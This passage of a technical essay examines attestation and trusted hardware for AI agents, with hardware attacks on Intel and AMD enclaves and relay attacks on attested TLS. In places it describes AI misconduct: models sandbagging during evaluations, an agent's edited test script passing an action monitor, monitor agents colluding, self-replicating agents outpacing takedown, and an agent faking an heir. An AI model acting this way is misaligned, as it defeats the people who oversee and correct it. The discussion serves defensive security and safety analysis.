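2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE. The TEE runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The result goes into a transparency log.
3. **Use.** Another TEE loads the model for customers, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the audit. With each answer, the customer gets evidence that links the question, the answer, the model and the score.

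A developer therefore can't submit a cautious model for the audit and serve a different one. Secret questions also make it harder to train a model on the test. But a score describes only the answers the model gave during the test. Schnabl and colleagues mention research on models that deliberately underperform during evaluations, and a TEE would sign such a score like any other.

They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. The enclave had no graphics processor, so it was very slow:

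| | Compressed model in the enclave | Uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this appears to be the figure for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The prices in the table give a ratio of about 48 for the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that protected graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

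An audit result applies only to the weights that were audited. If an agent fine-tunes its own model, the new file has a different hash, and the serving TEE won't serve it until someone has audited it. If each of the 500 answers takes 100 tokens, one test would take about seven and a half hours in the enclave. If the agent changed its weights every four hours, the audits would fall further behind with each version. At the speed of the ordinary graphics processor, the same test would take about four minutes.

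Compression is an exception. A developer can audit the compressed copy and serve the full model, and the signed pair of hashes shows that one came from the other. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation of an audit of the full model. That seems reasonable for toxic outputs, where the two models' scores were close, but less so for general knowledge, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in at once.

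The example agent has the opposite problem. Its weights never change, so its audit score would stay attached through any number of rewrites. But the auditor tested the model with the auditor's own prompts, while customers get answers that also depend on the agent's scaffold and on skills it wrote last week. The audit would need to cover the whole agent and be repeated each time the agent added a skill.

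### A record of how the weights changed

Chantasantitam and colleagues attest more of a model's history. Their system runs in a protected virtual machine with a protected graphics processor, and signs hashes of an operation's inputs and outputs. The evidence for fine-tuning includes hashes of the old model, the training settings, the dataset and the new model, while the evidence for a test includes hashes of the model, the questions and the score. By matching hashes across these records, a customer can trace an answer to the model that produced it, and trace that model to its training data and the earlier model it was fine-tuned from.

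Large training datasets don't fit in protected memory and have to stay on the host's disk, where the host could alter a record after the system has checked it. The system therefore hashes each record at the moment training reads it. Training usually reads the records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead. If training reads each record once, the result is

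*H* = *h*(*d*₁ ‖ 1) × *h*(*d*₂ ‖ 2) × … × *h*(*d_n* ‖ *n*)

where *dᵢ* is record *i* and *h* turns it into an element of a large finite field, so that the product has a fixed size. Multiplication gives the same result in any order. The record numbers are there because the host could otherwise supply record 7 when training asked for record 3, and record 3 when it asked for record 7.

According to the paper's abstract, common operations take less than 11% longer. The slowdown can be much larger when the system has to hash many small records from disk. Calculating statistics on a large collection of books took 577 minutes with the measurements and 332 without them, an increase of about 74%. When the dataset fitted in protected memory, the overhead was about 0.02%.

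The record of a change remains true after later changes. If the agent trains W0 into W1, and later W1 into W2, the customer can still verify both steps. But W0's test score doesn't apply to W1, because even a small amount of training can change a model's behavior, so each new version needs its own test. A customer could insist on both a training record and a new score before accepting each version.

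A human developer's training record is quite informative, since the hash may match a dataset that others have examined. A self-improving agent would probably train on material it had collected or written itself, which perhaps nobody else has examined.

### Attesting actions instead of code

If nobody can predict what the agent's new code will do, the customer can ask for evidence of what it has done. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose this for AI agents on research supercomputers. They are worried about an agent that has valid permissions but follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a data file. Their system, AEGIS, works as follows:

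1. Before a job starts, the site sets a profile of the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send.
2. On each machine, a monitor in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, connects to a network or starts a program.
3. Every second, a background program signs a report of these actions and sends it to a central verifier.
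4. The verifier compares the report with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to files, suspend it or end it.

The verifier also compares reports from different agents. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterward, they may be working together to smuggle out data.

Li and colleagues staged four attacks: a poisoned data file, a message left in a folder that several users share, a compromised tool, and two agents acting together. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. This is a tiny part of a scientific dataset, but more than the length of the coding agent's 32-byte data key.

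AEGIS raised no false alarms on six ordinary jobs, but these included only 42 actions. In a separate simulation of four attacks, it needed a list of known attack patterns to catch the compromised tool, while its other checks caught the other three attacks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the profile limits the protection AEGIS can provide.

The profile doesn't need renewal when the agent changes, because the same limits would apply even if the coding agent replaced its entire scaffold. But a report that the agent kept to the limits for the past hour is not evidence about the next hour, and the profile can't detect bad work that uses only permitted actions. For example, the edited run_tests.py opens the same files as the original and starts fewer programs, so it shouldn't trigger an alarm from AEGIS.

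Li and colleagues assume that the defender controls the monitors, the verifier and the signing keys, which makes sense when the supercomputing site is defending itself. If the coding agent's customer distrusts the operator, the customer would need, besides these reports, a hardware quote covering the monitor, the program that signs its reports and the kernel beneath them. The self-reporting problem would also return if the agent took over the kernel.

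## Can an AI system prove what code it will run in the future?

A user of the forum LessWrong asked how a running AI system could prove to another which source code it is running now and which it will run later. Sending the code is easy, but it is harder to give the other system a reason to believe that this code will determine what the sender does. Such proof matters most when two AI systems want to make a deal and neither can punish the other for breaking it.

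### Deals between programs that read each other

Suppose the coding agent and a rival company's agent agree to swap skill libraries. Each can send its real library or a worthless one, and they will never deal with each other again. Receiving a real library adds 5 to an agent's payoff, and sending one subtracts 2. In each cell, the coding agent's payoff comes first.

| | Rival sends its real library | Rival sends junk |
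|---|---|---|
| Coding agent sends its real library | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
| Coding agent sends junk | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The coding agent gets more by sending junk whether the rival does (0 instead of −2) or doesn't (5 instead of 3). The rival is in the same position, so both send junk and get 0, although each would get 3 if neither did.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, lets each player submit a program instead of choosing an action. A shared computer runs both programs, and each can read the other as a file. Suppose both players submit this one:

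*If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two programs match, so both cooperate. A player who submits anything else makes the other program defect and gets at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. He also proves that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The program is older than the name, and *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to a 1984 paper.

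Comparing text is fragile, because one extra space would end the cooperation. A more flexible program, DupocBot, cooperates if it can find a proof of at most *k* characters that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, which caused the Löbian obstacle, helps show that two copies of DupocBot cooperate, even though each seems to wait for the other. Let φ be the claim that both copies cooperate. If there is a proof of φ, both copies will find it and cooperate, so □φ → φ is true, and one can prove this by reading the programs. By Löb's theorem, φ then has a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) credits a 2022 paper by Critch and others with showing that this still works with a length limit, if *k* is large enough.

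Results in practice have been weaker. In a 2013 tournament, programmers submitted programs that could read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models read the other player's code, and this worked in several simple coordination games. But they wrote the players' strategies as readable code because another agent can learn very little from a neural network's weights, and much of the coding agent's behavior comes from its weights.

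Better attestation could undermine some AI safety methods. These methods have one AI system check or argue against another, and they fail if the two cooperate against the people in charge. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that knew more about each other cooperated more. They suggest that designers of such methods should control how much the systems can learn about each other. Attestation would give the systems more reliable information about each other, so an operator who uses one agent to monitor another might not want the two to exchange attestation quotes.

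### The program on display and the agent that acts

Tennenholtz's shared computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted, and his model assumes that the players then carry out the actions those programs choose. Two AI systems on separate servers have no such computer. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists as one problem for program equilibrium that code could be changed after inspection, but a system can also cheat without changing its code.

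In a comment included in *Proof of Collusion*, an essay on how AI systems might use cryptography to cooperate, Nisan Stiennon explains why proofs about a program don't show that an AI system will run it. An AI system, A1, writes a cooperative program, A2, such as DupocBot. A1 shows A2 to its partner, claims that A2 is its own source code, and proves whatever the partner wants to know about A2, so the partner cooperates. A1 then ignores A2 and defects. The proofs about A2 were correct, but A2 didn't make the decision.

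Better proofs don't help. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a secret program has some property without revealing the program, but Allen and colleagues point out that it gives no assurance that the agent one is dealing with runs that program. Stiennon thinks A1 could prove that it is A2 by combining secure enclaves, a measured start-up, audits of chip factories and proofs about chip designs. That would be a lot of work, and it is worth asking what such a combination would establish. The rival would like to know three things about the coding agent:

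- The program it has seen is running.
- Nobody will change that program before the deal is over.
- Nothing else acts for the coding agent's side.

Attestation supports the claim that the program is running, though the measurement may be out of date or the hardware may have reported it incorrectly.

An attestation quote is evidence of what code a system will run in the future only if the program doesn't change itself. If the measured code is small and an auditor can see that it never loads or writes new code, then the trusted execution environment will run the same code until it stops. A coding agent built to rewrite itself can't offer this assurance.

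Attestation can't show that nothing else acts for the coding agent's side, because the operator may own other machines that the quote doesn't cover. In principle, the rival could demand that the operator use all its spare computing power to solve hard puzzles, leaving none to run a second agent. But the rival would have to know how much computing power the operator has, and an operator with a faster way to solve the puzzles would still have some left for a second agent.

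### Binding the keys instead of the AI

The rival doesn't really need to know everything the operator will ever run. It needs to know that the other side can't take its library and send junk. The two agents can arrange this with a small attested program, a broker, that both of them check in advance:

1. The broker creates a key pair inside its TEE. Each agent checks a quote that contains the broker's measurement and public key.
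2. Each agent encrypts its library to that key and sends it.
3. The broker tests both libraries on tasks the agents have agreed on.
4. If both pass, the broker sends each library to the other agent. Otherwise, it erases both.

Neither agent has proved anything about its own code. The coding agent could rewrite itself completely between steps 2 and 4 without harming the rival, because only the broker can open the coding agent's library or decide what happens to it. The test must be able to detect junk.

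The same approach can support longer-term promises. An attested program creates a key that never leaves the TEE and uses it only according to a fixed rule. Any payment from the account that the key controls must therefore follow that rule, whatever other programs the owner runs. The owner cannot prove that no other program acts for them, but can make the narrower claim that no other program can use this key. An auditor can check that claim by reading the program, including any rule for handing the key to a successor.

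The promise covers only actions that need the key. An agent whose attested wallet never pays more than $100 at a time can open another wallet without that limit. The rival must therefore make sure that what it cares about, such as the money or a recognised signature, depends on the key in the TEE.

Because the host can also switch the machine off, it is much easier to promise that something won't happen than that it will. If the host cuts the power, the wallet still can't pay anyone more than $100, but it can't pay its bills either. The broker has the same weakness. If the rival owns the host, the rival could wait until it receives the coding agent's library, then cut the power before the broker sends the other library. It would be safer to use a host with no interest in the deal, or to have a payment held elsewhere that goes to the injured party if the broker doesn't finish by a deadline.

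### An account with a seven-day lock

The chatbot tee_hee_he, which began posting on X on 29 October 2024, is an example of a program with sole control of its credentials. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how its developers tried to show that no human was writing its posts. They couldn't just promise to forget the password, because nobody could check that they had.

The developers ran the bot in an Intel TDX virtual machine and gave it an email account and an X account. The transfer worked like this:

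1. The program logged in to the email account, checked that the account had no recovery options, and changed the password to one it had generated inside the TEE.
2. It did the same with the X account's password and linked that account to the email address it now controlled.
3. It removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions from the X account, so that the developers had no other way in.
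4. It requested a quote that included the name of the X account.

Step 4 links the evidence to the account because the measured program requests such a quote only after taking over the account. The quote therefore shows both which program was running and that the takeover happened. The program also created an Ethereum wallet key, which never left the TEE.

The lock lasted seven days from launch, after which the program would print the credentials to a log so that a human administrator could recover the account. During that week, followers had good reason to believe that the developers couldn't post from the account. Afterward, the same quote would still pass a signature check, but the developers might have the password. A follower would have to read the source code to know this.

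Phala, which made the software that ran the virtual machine, explains in *TEE Meme Coin Community* what the quote covered. A runtime register recorded the hash of a settings file, which named the bot's program by the program's hash. The file also contained passwords for outside services, so the developers couldn't publish it. They published a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the recorded hash had the right program name in the right place. The proof checked only that one line, and the hidden remainder could include start-up options that change what the program does. Phala also acknowledged that outsiders could not yet fully reproduce the base image from source.

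The language model ran outside the TEE. The bot sent its requests through a service called OpenRouter, which Nous Research explicitly trusted to run the right model. Someone who controlled OpenRouter could therefore have written the bot's posts without needing its password. X and the email provider could presumably also have taken the accounts back.

Nous Research says that its developers could not tamper with the bot but could "pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran it. Together with the seven-day limit, this seems a sensible amount of control to keep, because the experiment required preventing the developers from posting, but not from stopping the bot or eventually recovering it.

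### Code that nobody can correct

A developer could make the promise more credible by leaving out the timer, but a mistake in the program would then be permanent.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider AI systems that pay for their own operation and need no human to keep them going. They describe four levels. An agent at Level 1 depends on a sponsor. At Level 2, it controls its own funds, for example through the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and expects to earn at least what it spends on computing and services. But whoever runs its server can still shut it down, however much money it has. An agent at Level 3 rents new servers and copies itself to them, and it survives if

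λ_spawn > λ_takedown

meaning that new copies appear faster than others can remove them. At Level 4, it also rewrites its own strategies and code.

If a Level 4 agent kept its keys in TEEs, its developer couldn't take them back, and switching off one host would do little to stop the agent because the others would keep running. Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility, but the evidence they give is mixed. One agent reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, while a leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects in a 2025 freelance benchmark. Today's agents would probably do better. Qu and colleagues also warn that agents often lose abilities when they modify themselves, which is a strong reason to make sure someone can undo the changes.

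*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which the owner of such an agent dies. The agent keeps its keys in a TEE, trades on a blockchain and pays its own bills. It doesn't detect that its owner is gone, and nobody corrects it as it drifts. It stops if it runs out of money, but anyone can revive it by sending more.

Their paper is speculative design and doesn't show how likely its events are. It includes a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every such agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Hu and Fangting then describe ways to evade the rule. Thieves forge a death certificate to inherit a living person's agents. The registry demands stronger proof, but eventually an agent hires people to pass the identity checks, invents a human heir and inherits itself. The scenario shows a real difficulty, since thieves could use any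 procedure for recovering a dead owner's agent to steal one from a living owner.

One could avoid drift by making the agent unable to change. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent whose weights come from its private key:

*W* = HKDF(*sk*, tag)

where *sk* is the key and HKDF is a function that stretches it into as many pseudorandom numbers as the network needs. The agent publishes a hash of *W* at the start. At every later step, it has to give the blockchain a proof that it is still using those weights, so anyone can check that its network has not changed. It ran for 2.36 days on a test version of the Solana blockchain, and the blockchain rejected a substituted network.

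This supports the claim that nobody will change the program, at least for the weights, and it doesn't rely on a TEE. But the network has only 416 weights and can't learn, since any training would break the link to the key. A useful model's weights come from training, so they can't also be pseudorandom numbers derived from a key. Suzuki acknowledges that the operator can still halt or seize the agent.

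A developer who wants to make a credible promise but still be able to correct the agent should probably lock as little of its code as possible. The wallet rule can be permanent or last for a stated time, while people remain free to repair everything else.

### Contracts about actions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes contracts that cover what an agent does during one piece of work, but not its code. The agent runs inside an attested sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the world only through a fixed set of tools. With every tool call, it must supply a formal proof that the call complies with the contract. The Airlock makes the call only after checking that the proof is correct.

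In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment:

- The bookings cost at most 2,000 euros in total, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10.

Before work starts, both sides check the Airlock by remote attestation. The family gives the Airlock the passport and a 300-euro fee. The two sides also agree on an "expert" that rates hotels from photos and reviews. In this case, the expert is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt.

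The agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent requests a rating, gets a 5, requests another and gets the same 5. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books it for 900 euros, which is easy to justify because the rating is above the minimum of 7 and the price is below the limit of 2,000. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock can block both actions without recognising the commission or the trick in the email. When the agent can prove that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

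What the agent has to prove for each call is, in simplified form:

for every state *s* that the agent can't rule out, and every state *s′* that the call might lead to, *C*(*s′*) holds

where *C* means that all the clauses are satisfied. A written description of each tool lists the states a call might lead to, including answers from outside services and changes such as a hotel's cancellation. The call must also be one that the description covers, since otherwise a call with no listed outcomes would pass automatically. The Airlock works out the statement itself, so the agent can't substitute an easier one.

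The Airlock is a kind of measured supervisor, but the agent does the difficult reasoning and the Airlock only checks it. Unlike Liu and colleagues' loader, the Airlock doesn't check the agent's code, so the agency's agent could replace its scaffold and model halfway through without a new attestation. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold for every possible agent, including a malicious one, and checked the proof by computer.

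The theorem assumes that the tool descriptions are accurate. If a hotel could add a fee that the booking tool's description doesn't allow for, the family might pay more than 2,000 euros. The expert could also give a bad hotel an 8 because of fake reviews, and the contract would treat that rating as true. Ciliberto and colleagues say that writing a contract that captures what people want is a substantial task, and they hope that reusable templates will help. The paper covers one agent under one contract.

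The contract also can't bind the agency's other software. Both sides can read the Airlock's log, so the agency learns when the family will be away, and another of its programs could use that information. The passport is better protected because the Airlock never shows the agent the passport's contents.

Ciliberto and colleagues say that anyone may host an Airlock, because the parties check the code it runs rather than the host's identity. But the host still matters for the refund. The Airlock is supposed to return the 300 euros automatically if the work isn't finished within 30 days, and it can't do that if someone has switched it off. The family would therefore be wise not to let the travel agency host it.

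## How far can the hardware and the connection be trusted?

The measured supervisor, the broker and the Airlock all depend on quotes. A quote can be trusted only if its signing key stays secret inside the processor and the quote comes from the machine at the other end of the customer's connection. Researchers have shown that attackers can break both conditions, sometimes very cheaply.

### What attacks on the hardware have achieved

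In *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2022) surveyed the published attacks on Intel's SGX and tested two commercial products that relied on it. Some attacks reveal only which parts of memory a program uses, and a careful developer can write code whose memory use reveals little. Others recover an enclave's contents or the processor's attestation key, often within seconds. With leaked keys, the researchers could run SGX enclaves in an emulator on almost any computer, including ones with AMD or Apple processors.

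On Secret Network, one of the products, the researchers registered a server with a publicly known flaw. They had not put up enough money to help approve transactions, but the network still gave the server's enclave the consensus seed. They extracted the seed, which decrypts the private data of every program on the network. Secret Network then stopped admitting machines with that flaw, but it couldn't easily change the seed, and a new seed would not have protected old transactions.

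Intel can often repair such flaws with an update, and attestation then marks unpatched machines as out of date. But the updates reach computers through motherboard makers, who took about 52 days to cover half of their products. The other product, the disc player PowerDVD, accepted out-of-date machines because its users could hardly be expected to keep updating them. After each new flaw, the coding agent's customers would also have to choose between doing without the service for weeks and sending source code to a machine with a known weakness.

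In 2025, researchers published three attacks that require opening a server and fitting a device inside it. WireTap uses second-hand parts costing less than $1,000 (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*) and extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes (SC Media, *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*). The device for Battering RAM costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to newer servers, according to a summary by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026, *Poster*).

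Two attacks from 2026 need no physical access. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* (Tom's Hardware) describes Fabricked, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes BadFuse.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What it yielded | Fix for existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (Intel SGX) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | None planned |
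| Battering RAM (Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP) | Physical | Under €50 | Protected memory and an attestation-related key on Intel; forged reports on AMD | None planned by AMD; partial protection on some newer Intel chips |
| TEE.fail (Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) | Physical | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD | None planned; Intel can't fix it by microcode update |
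| Fabricked (AMD SEV-SNP) | Control of the host's software | No special hardware | Protected memory and forged reports | AMD has issued updates |
| BadFuse (AMD EPYC Milan) | Control of the host's software and firmware | No special hardware | The chip's root secret; forged reports for any firmware version | AMD saw no need for action |

De Meulemeester, Van Bulck and Oswald (2026) report that the Battering RAM attack worked on AMD machines with the latest firmware. The Intel machines attacked in TEE.fail also had Intel's highest trust status, so a customer who insisted on full updates would have accepted those machines.

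### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD mostly reply that their products don't claim to stop such attacks. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. It did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. An optional feature on some newer processors can help against Battering RAM, but Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) still treats these physical attacks as out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) give the same reason for planning no mitigations.

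Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a design choice Intel made when it moved SGX from personal computers to servers. Intel raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB and gave up some of the earlier protections. New processors could restore those protections, but a software update can't.

AMD sometimes fixes a problem that it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run code on the chip's security processor. AMD released firmware updates for the flaw anyway.

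The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that trusts its cloud provider to guard the building. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many services use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator, and some advertising encourages them. Nvidia claims that its protection works against "anyone with physical access to the servers", according to an Ars Technica article that Wombatech reproduced as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

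AMD's reply to BadFuse is harder to defend. AMD designed its signing keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. The chip starts with a root secret, *s*₂₅₅, and repeatedly hashes it:

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ)

In simplified form, firmware version *i* gets a key derived from a secret, *s*ᵢ. Someone who breaks version 10 can compute the secrets for versions 9 and below, but would have to reverse the hash to get the secret for version 11. Anyone who has the root secret can compute all of them, and BadFuse extracts it from the first generation of SEV-SNP processors.

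AMD's internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on another attack, MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. But the protection against that flaw relies on verifiers seeing which firmware a machine is running, and BadFuse lets an attacker falsify that information. A report that a Milan processor has the latest fixes is therefore weak evidence when the operator may be hostile. A cautious verifier could refuse all Milan processors.

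### When an attestation key leaks

Someone with a processor's signing key can choose everything that goes into a quote. They can copy the customer's fresh challenge, insert the approved measurement and their own public key, claim that the firmware is current, and sign the result on a laptop. The signature is valid, and the certificates lead back to the manufacturer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail team forged a quote with nonsensical measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

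With a leaked key, the coding agent's operator could claim the measurement 7c1e while running any program outside a TEE. It could make up a list of harmless scripts, apply the extend rule to them, and put the resulting register value in the quote. It could also claim to run a supervisor, a proof checker or an Airlock. The forgery works whether or not the agent has modified itself, because the operator doesn't need to run the agent.

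A leaked key could also undo a careful handover. A forger who has the key can claim V1's measurement, b306, and receive V0's keys, even if V0, V1 and the processor they run on are sound. The leaked key could come from any processor that V0 accepts, including one the forger bought for the purpose. The customers' argument by induction must therefore also assume that no key V0 accepts has leaked.

A protected graphics processor doesn't solve the problem. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from another computer as if it came from theirs, then ran the workload without protection. A customer could see valid evidence for both the agent and the hardware running its model when neither was protected.

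Manufacturers can revoke a leaked key only if they find out about the leak. In the older SGX protocol, each revoked machine also made attestation slower. Van Schaik and colleagues calculate that an attacker who compromised about 720,000 machines in one group and published their keys could make each attestation in that group take about an hour. They put the cost of this attack at $36 million.

A customer can instead accept only processors on a list of those known to be in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services are adopting such lists or checking a machine's location. Intel notes that platform owners can identify the certificates of the machines they control, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes having an organisation endorse its own machines. This approach works well for a customer who trusts a large cloud company but not the small firm that rents servers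 from it. It is much less useful to a regulator who distrusts the company that owns the building.

### The operator has access that the AI system lacks

All the attacks in the table start from outside the protected environment. The operator can open the server or replace the host's software, but the coding agent runs inside a virtual machine and can't physically handle the server or control the host. It would have to escape the virtual machine before it could use Fabricked or BadFuse, and it would need someone's help to use the physical attacks.

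A quote is therefore better evidence against a misbehaving agent than against a misbehaving operator. If the customer trusts the people who run the data centre, the physical attacks matter little unless an insider or intruder gets physical access to the hardware. KU Leuven gives maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of how an attacker might get that access.

The operator could also give the agent this access by mistake. Maintaining servers is an obvious job for a coding agent, and an agent that installs firmware on the machine hosting its own TEE would have the kind of control that the two software attacks require. An operator that wants its quotes to constrain the agent should not let it administer that machine.

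### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

A customer can also receive a genuine quote and still send data to an attacker. Many services combine attestation with TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web connections, in what is called *attested TLS*. In the basic exchange, the customer encrypts data to the public key in the quote. In TLS 1.3, the two ends instead combine fresh random values into a shared secret, *g^xy*, and derive the encryption keys from it. The server's long-term key only signs the exchange.

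In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar (2026) describes work with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet on designs that send the quote while the connection is being set up. They used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, to examine seven ways of linking the quote to the connection. These use random values from the client, the server's public key, an early TLS value, or combinations of the three. None links the quote to *g^xy*, and all seven allow a *relay attack*, in which the customer checks a quote from a genuine TEE but shares the encryption keys with another machine.

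The attack is hard to carry out. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, an attacker exploiting the vulnerability recorded in Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, must first extract the server's temporary TLS key from the TEE, through physical access or an advanced software attack. Even with the key stolen, the attacker may have broken in only once, and a good protocol would stop them from using that key on later connections.

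In the related *diversion attack*, someone redirects the customer from the intended server to a compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) attributes this to the protocol's focus on which software a machine runs rather than where it is. The main paper on the subject appears to be *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, which *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites as a 2026 conference paper by Sardar, Aura and others. Diversion makes a leaked attestation key more useful, because the attacker needs only one vulnerable machine and a way to send customers to it.

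Sardar names four affected implementations: Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a demonstration from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp. Cocos AI accepted the finding in *TLS and TEEs* and issued an advisory with a severity rating of 7.8 out of 10. The public catalogue entry lists a severity of 7.5 and covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2.

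An earlier audit of Meta's service missed the relay attack, and Sardar notes that the audit didn't use formal methods. It did find a simpler fault. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the service's reports had contained no timestamp or random value from the client, so an attacker who compromised a TEE once could have replayed its report indefinitely.

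Sardar and colleagues propose adding a cryptographic link to the shared secret. Their paper *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) says that a competing draft's link contains no shared secret and so still allows relay attacks. The system in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead attests that the server's contribution to *g^xy* came from inside the TEE, and holds back outgoing data until this check succeeds. It needs no changes to the application or its TLS software.

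It may be simpler to attest after the connection is open and tie the quote to secrets held only by its two endpoints. The same method could be used for the repeated checks that a self-modifying agent needs.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) argues that the flaw is in how services attach attestation to a connection, not in the hardware root of trust. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the distinction is sound. Better protocols can fix relay attacks on existing machines, but they can't detect a quote signed with a leaked key. In July, *Intra-handshakefail* (Sardar, 2026) reported that five more vulnerabilities were in confidential disclosure, so more repairs are probably coming.

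### A measurement that nobody can rebuild

Even with sound hardware and a secure connection, the customer needs to know which source code produced the measurement. To select the 115 TEE deployments they studied, Wilde and colleagues started with 232 entries on a public list of SGX projects and 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They kept the active projects whose software ran in a TEE, and dropped products that customers could buy only after contacting the seller.

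They could reproduce only 10 of the 115 measurements. The paper's abstract says that 80% of deployments lacked source code, a reference measurement or both, but the counts work out to 77%.

Build tools seem to affect whether a project can be reproduced. Among the 84 non-academic projects, the researchers reproduced three of the seven that used tools designed to pin every dependency, compared with three of the 57 with no identified build system. The differences between Intel's and AMD's technologies were not statistically significant.

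Many of the causes of mismatched builds were mundane. One Microsoft project matched only when the researchers used the same folder path as the original build machine. Two other products generated a new certificate during every build, so no two builds could match. Secret Network's SGX enclave includes a signature made with an undisclosed key, so its validators can approve an upgrade's measurement but can't confirm which source code produced it. The build of the network's newer AMD version did match.

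Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers of SGX projects, and 10 said that their projects neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. At six versions a day, the coding agent would produce 42 images a week for somebody to rebuild. It might also install packages while it works, and their exact versions could be hard to recover later. Customers who saw harmless mismatches every day would probably start ignoring all mismatches, including any caused by a backdoor.

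The agent's Python scripts are easier to verify because they aren't compiled, so their hashes identify the source directly. The agent could also do the tedious work for its compiled parts, using a build system that records every dependency. The operator could refuse to deploy any image that a separate machine fails to rebuild.

### Checking without the machine's own report

A verifier who doubts the processor's signature can examine what enters and leaves the machine. Proposals for near-term compute verification use *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. With the coding agent, a check could work like this:

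1. Before a job, the operator signs hashes of the model, scaffold and skills. After the job, it signs hashes of the inputs, the random numbers used and any new versions of the files.
2. A tap under the inspector's control records what crosses the cable.
3. The inspector picks some jobs at random, and the operator supplies the files that match the signed hashes.
4. A separate machine that both sides trust repeats the work, and the inspector compares the results with the tap's record.

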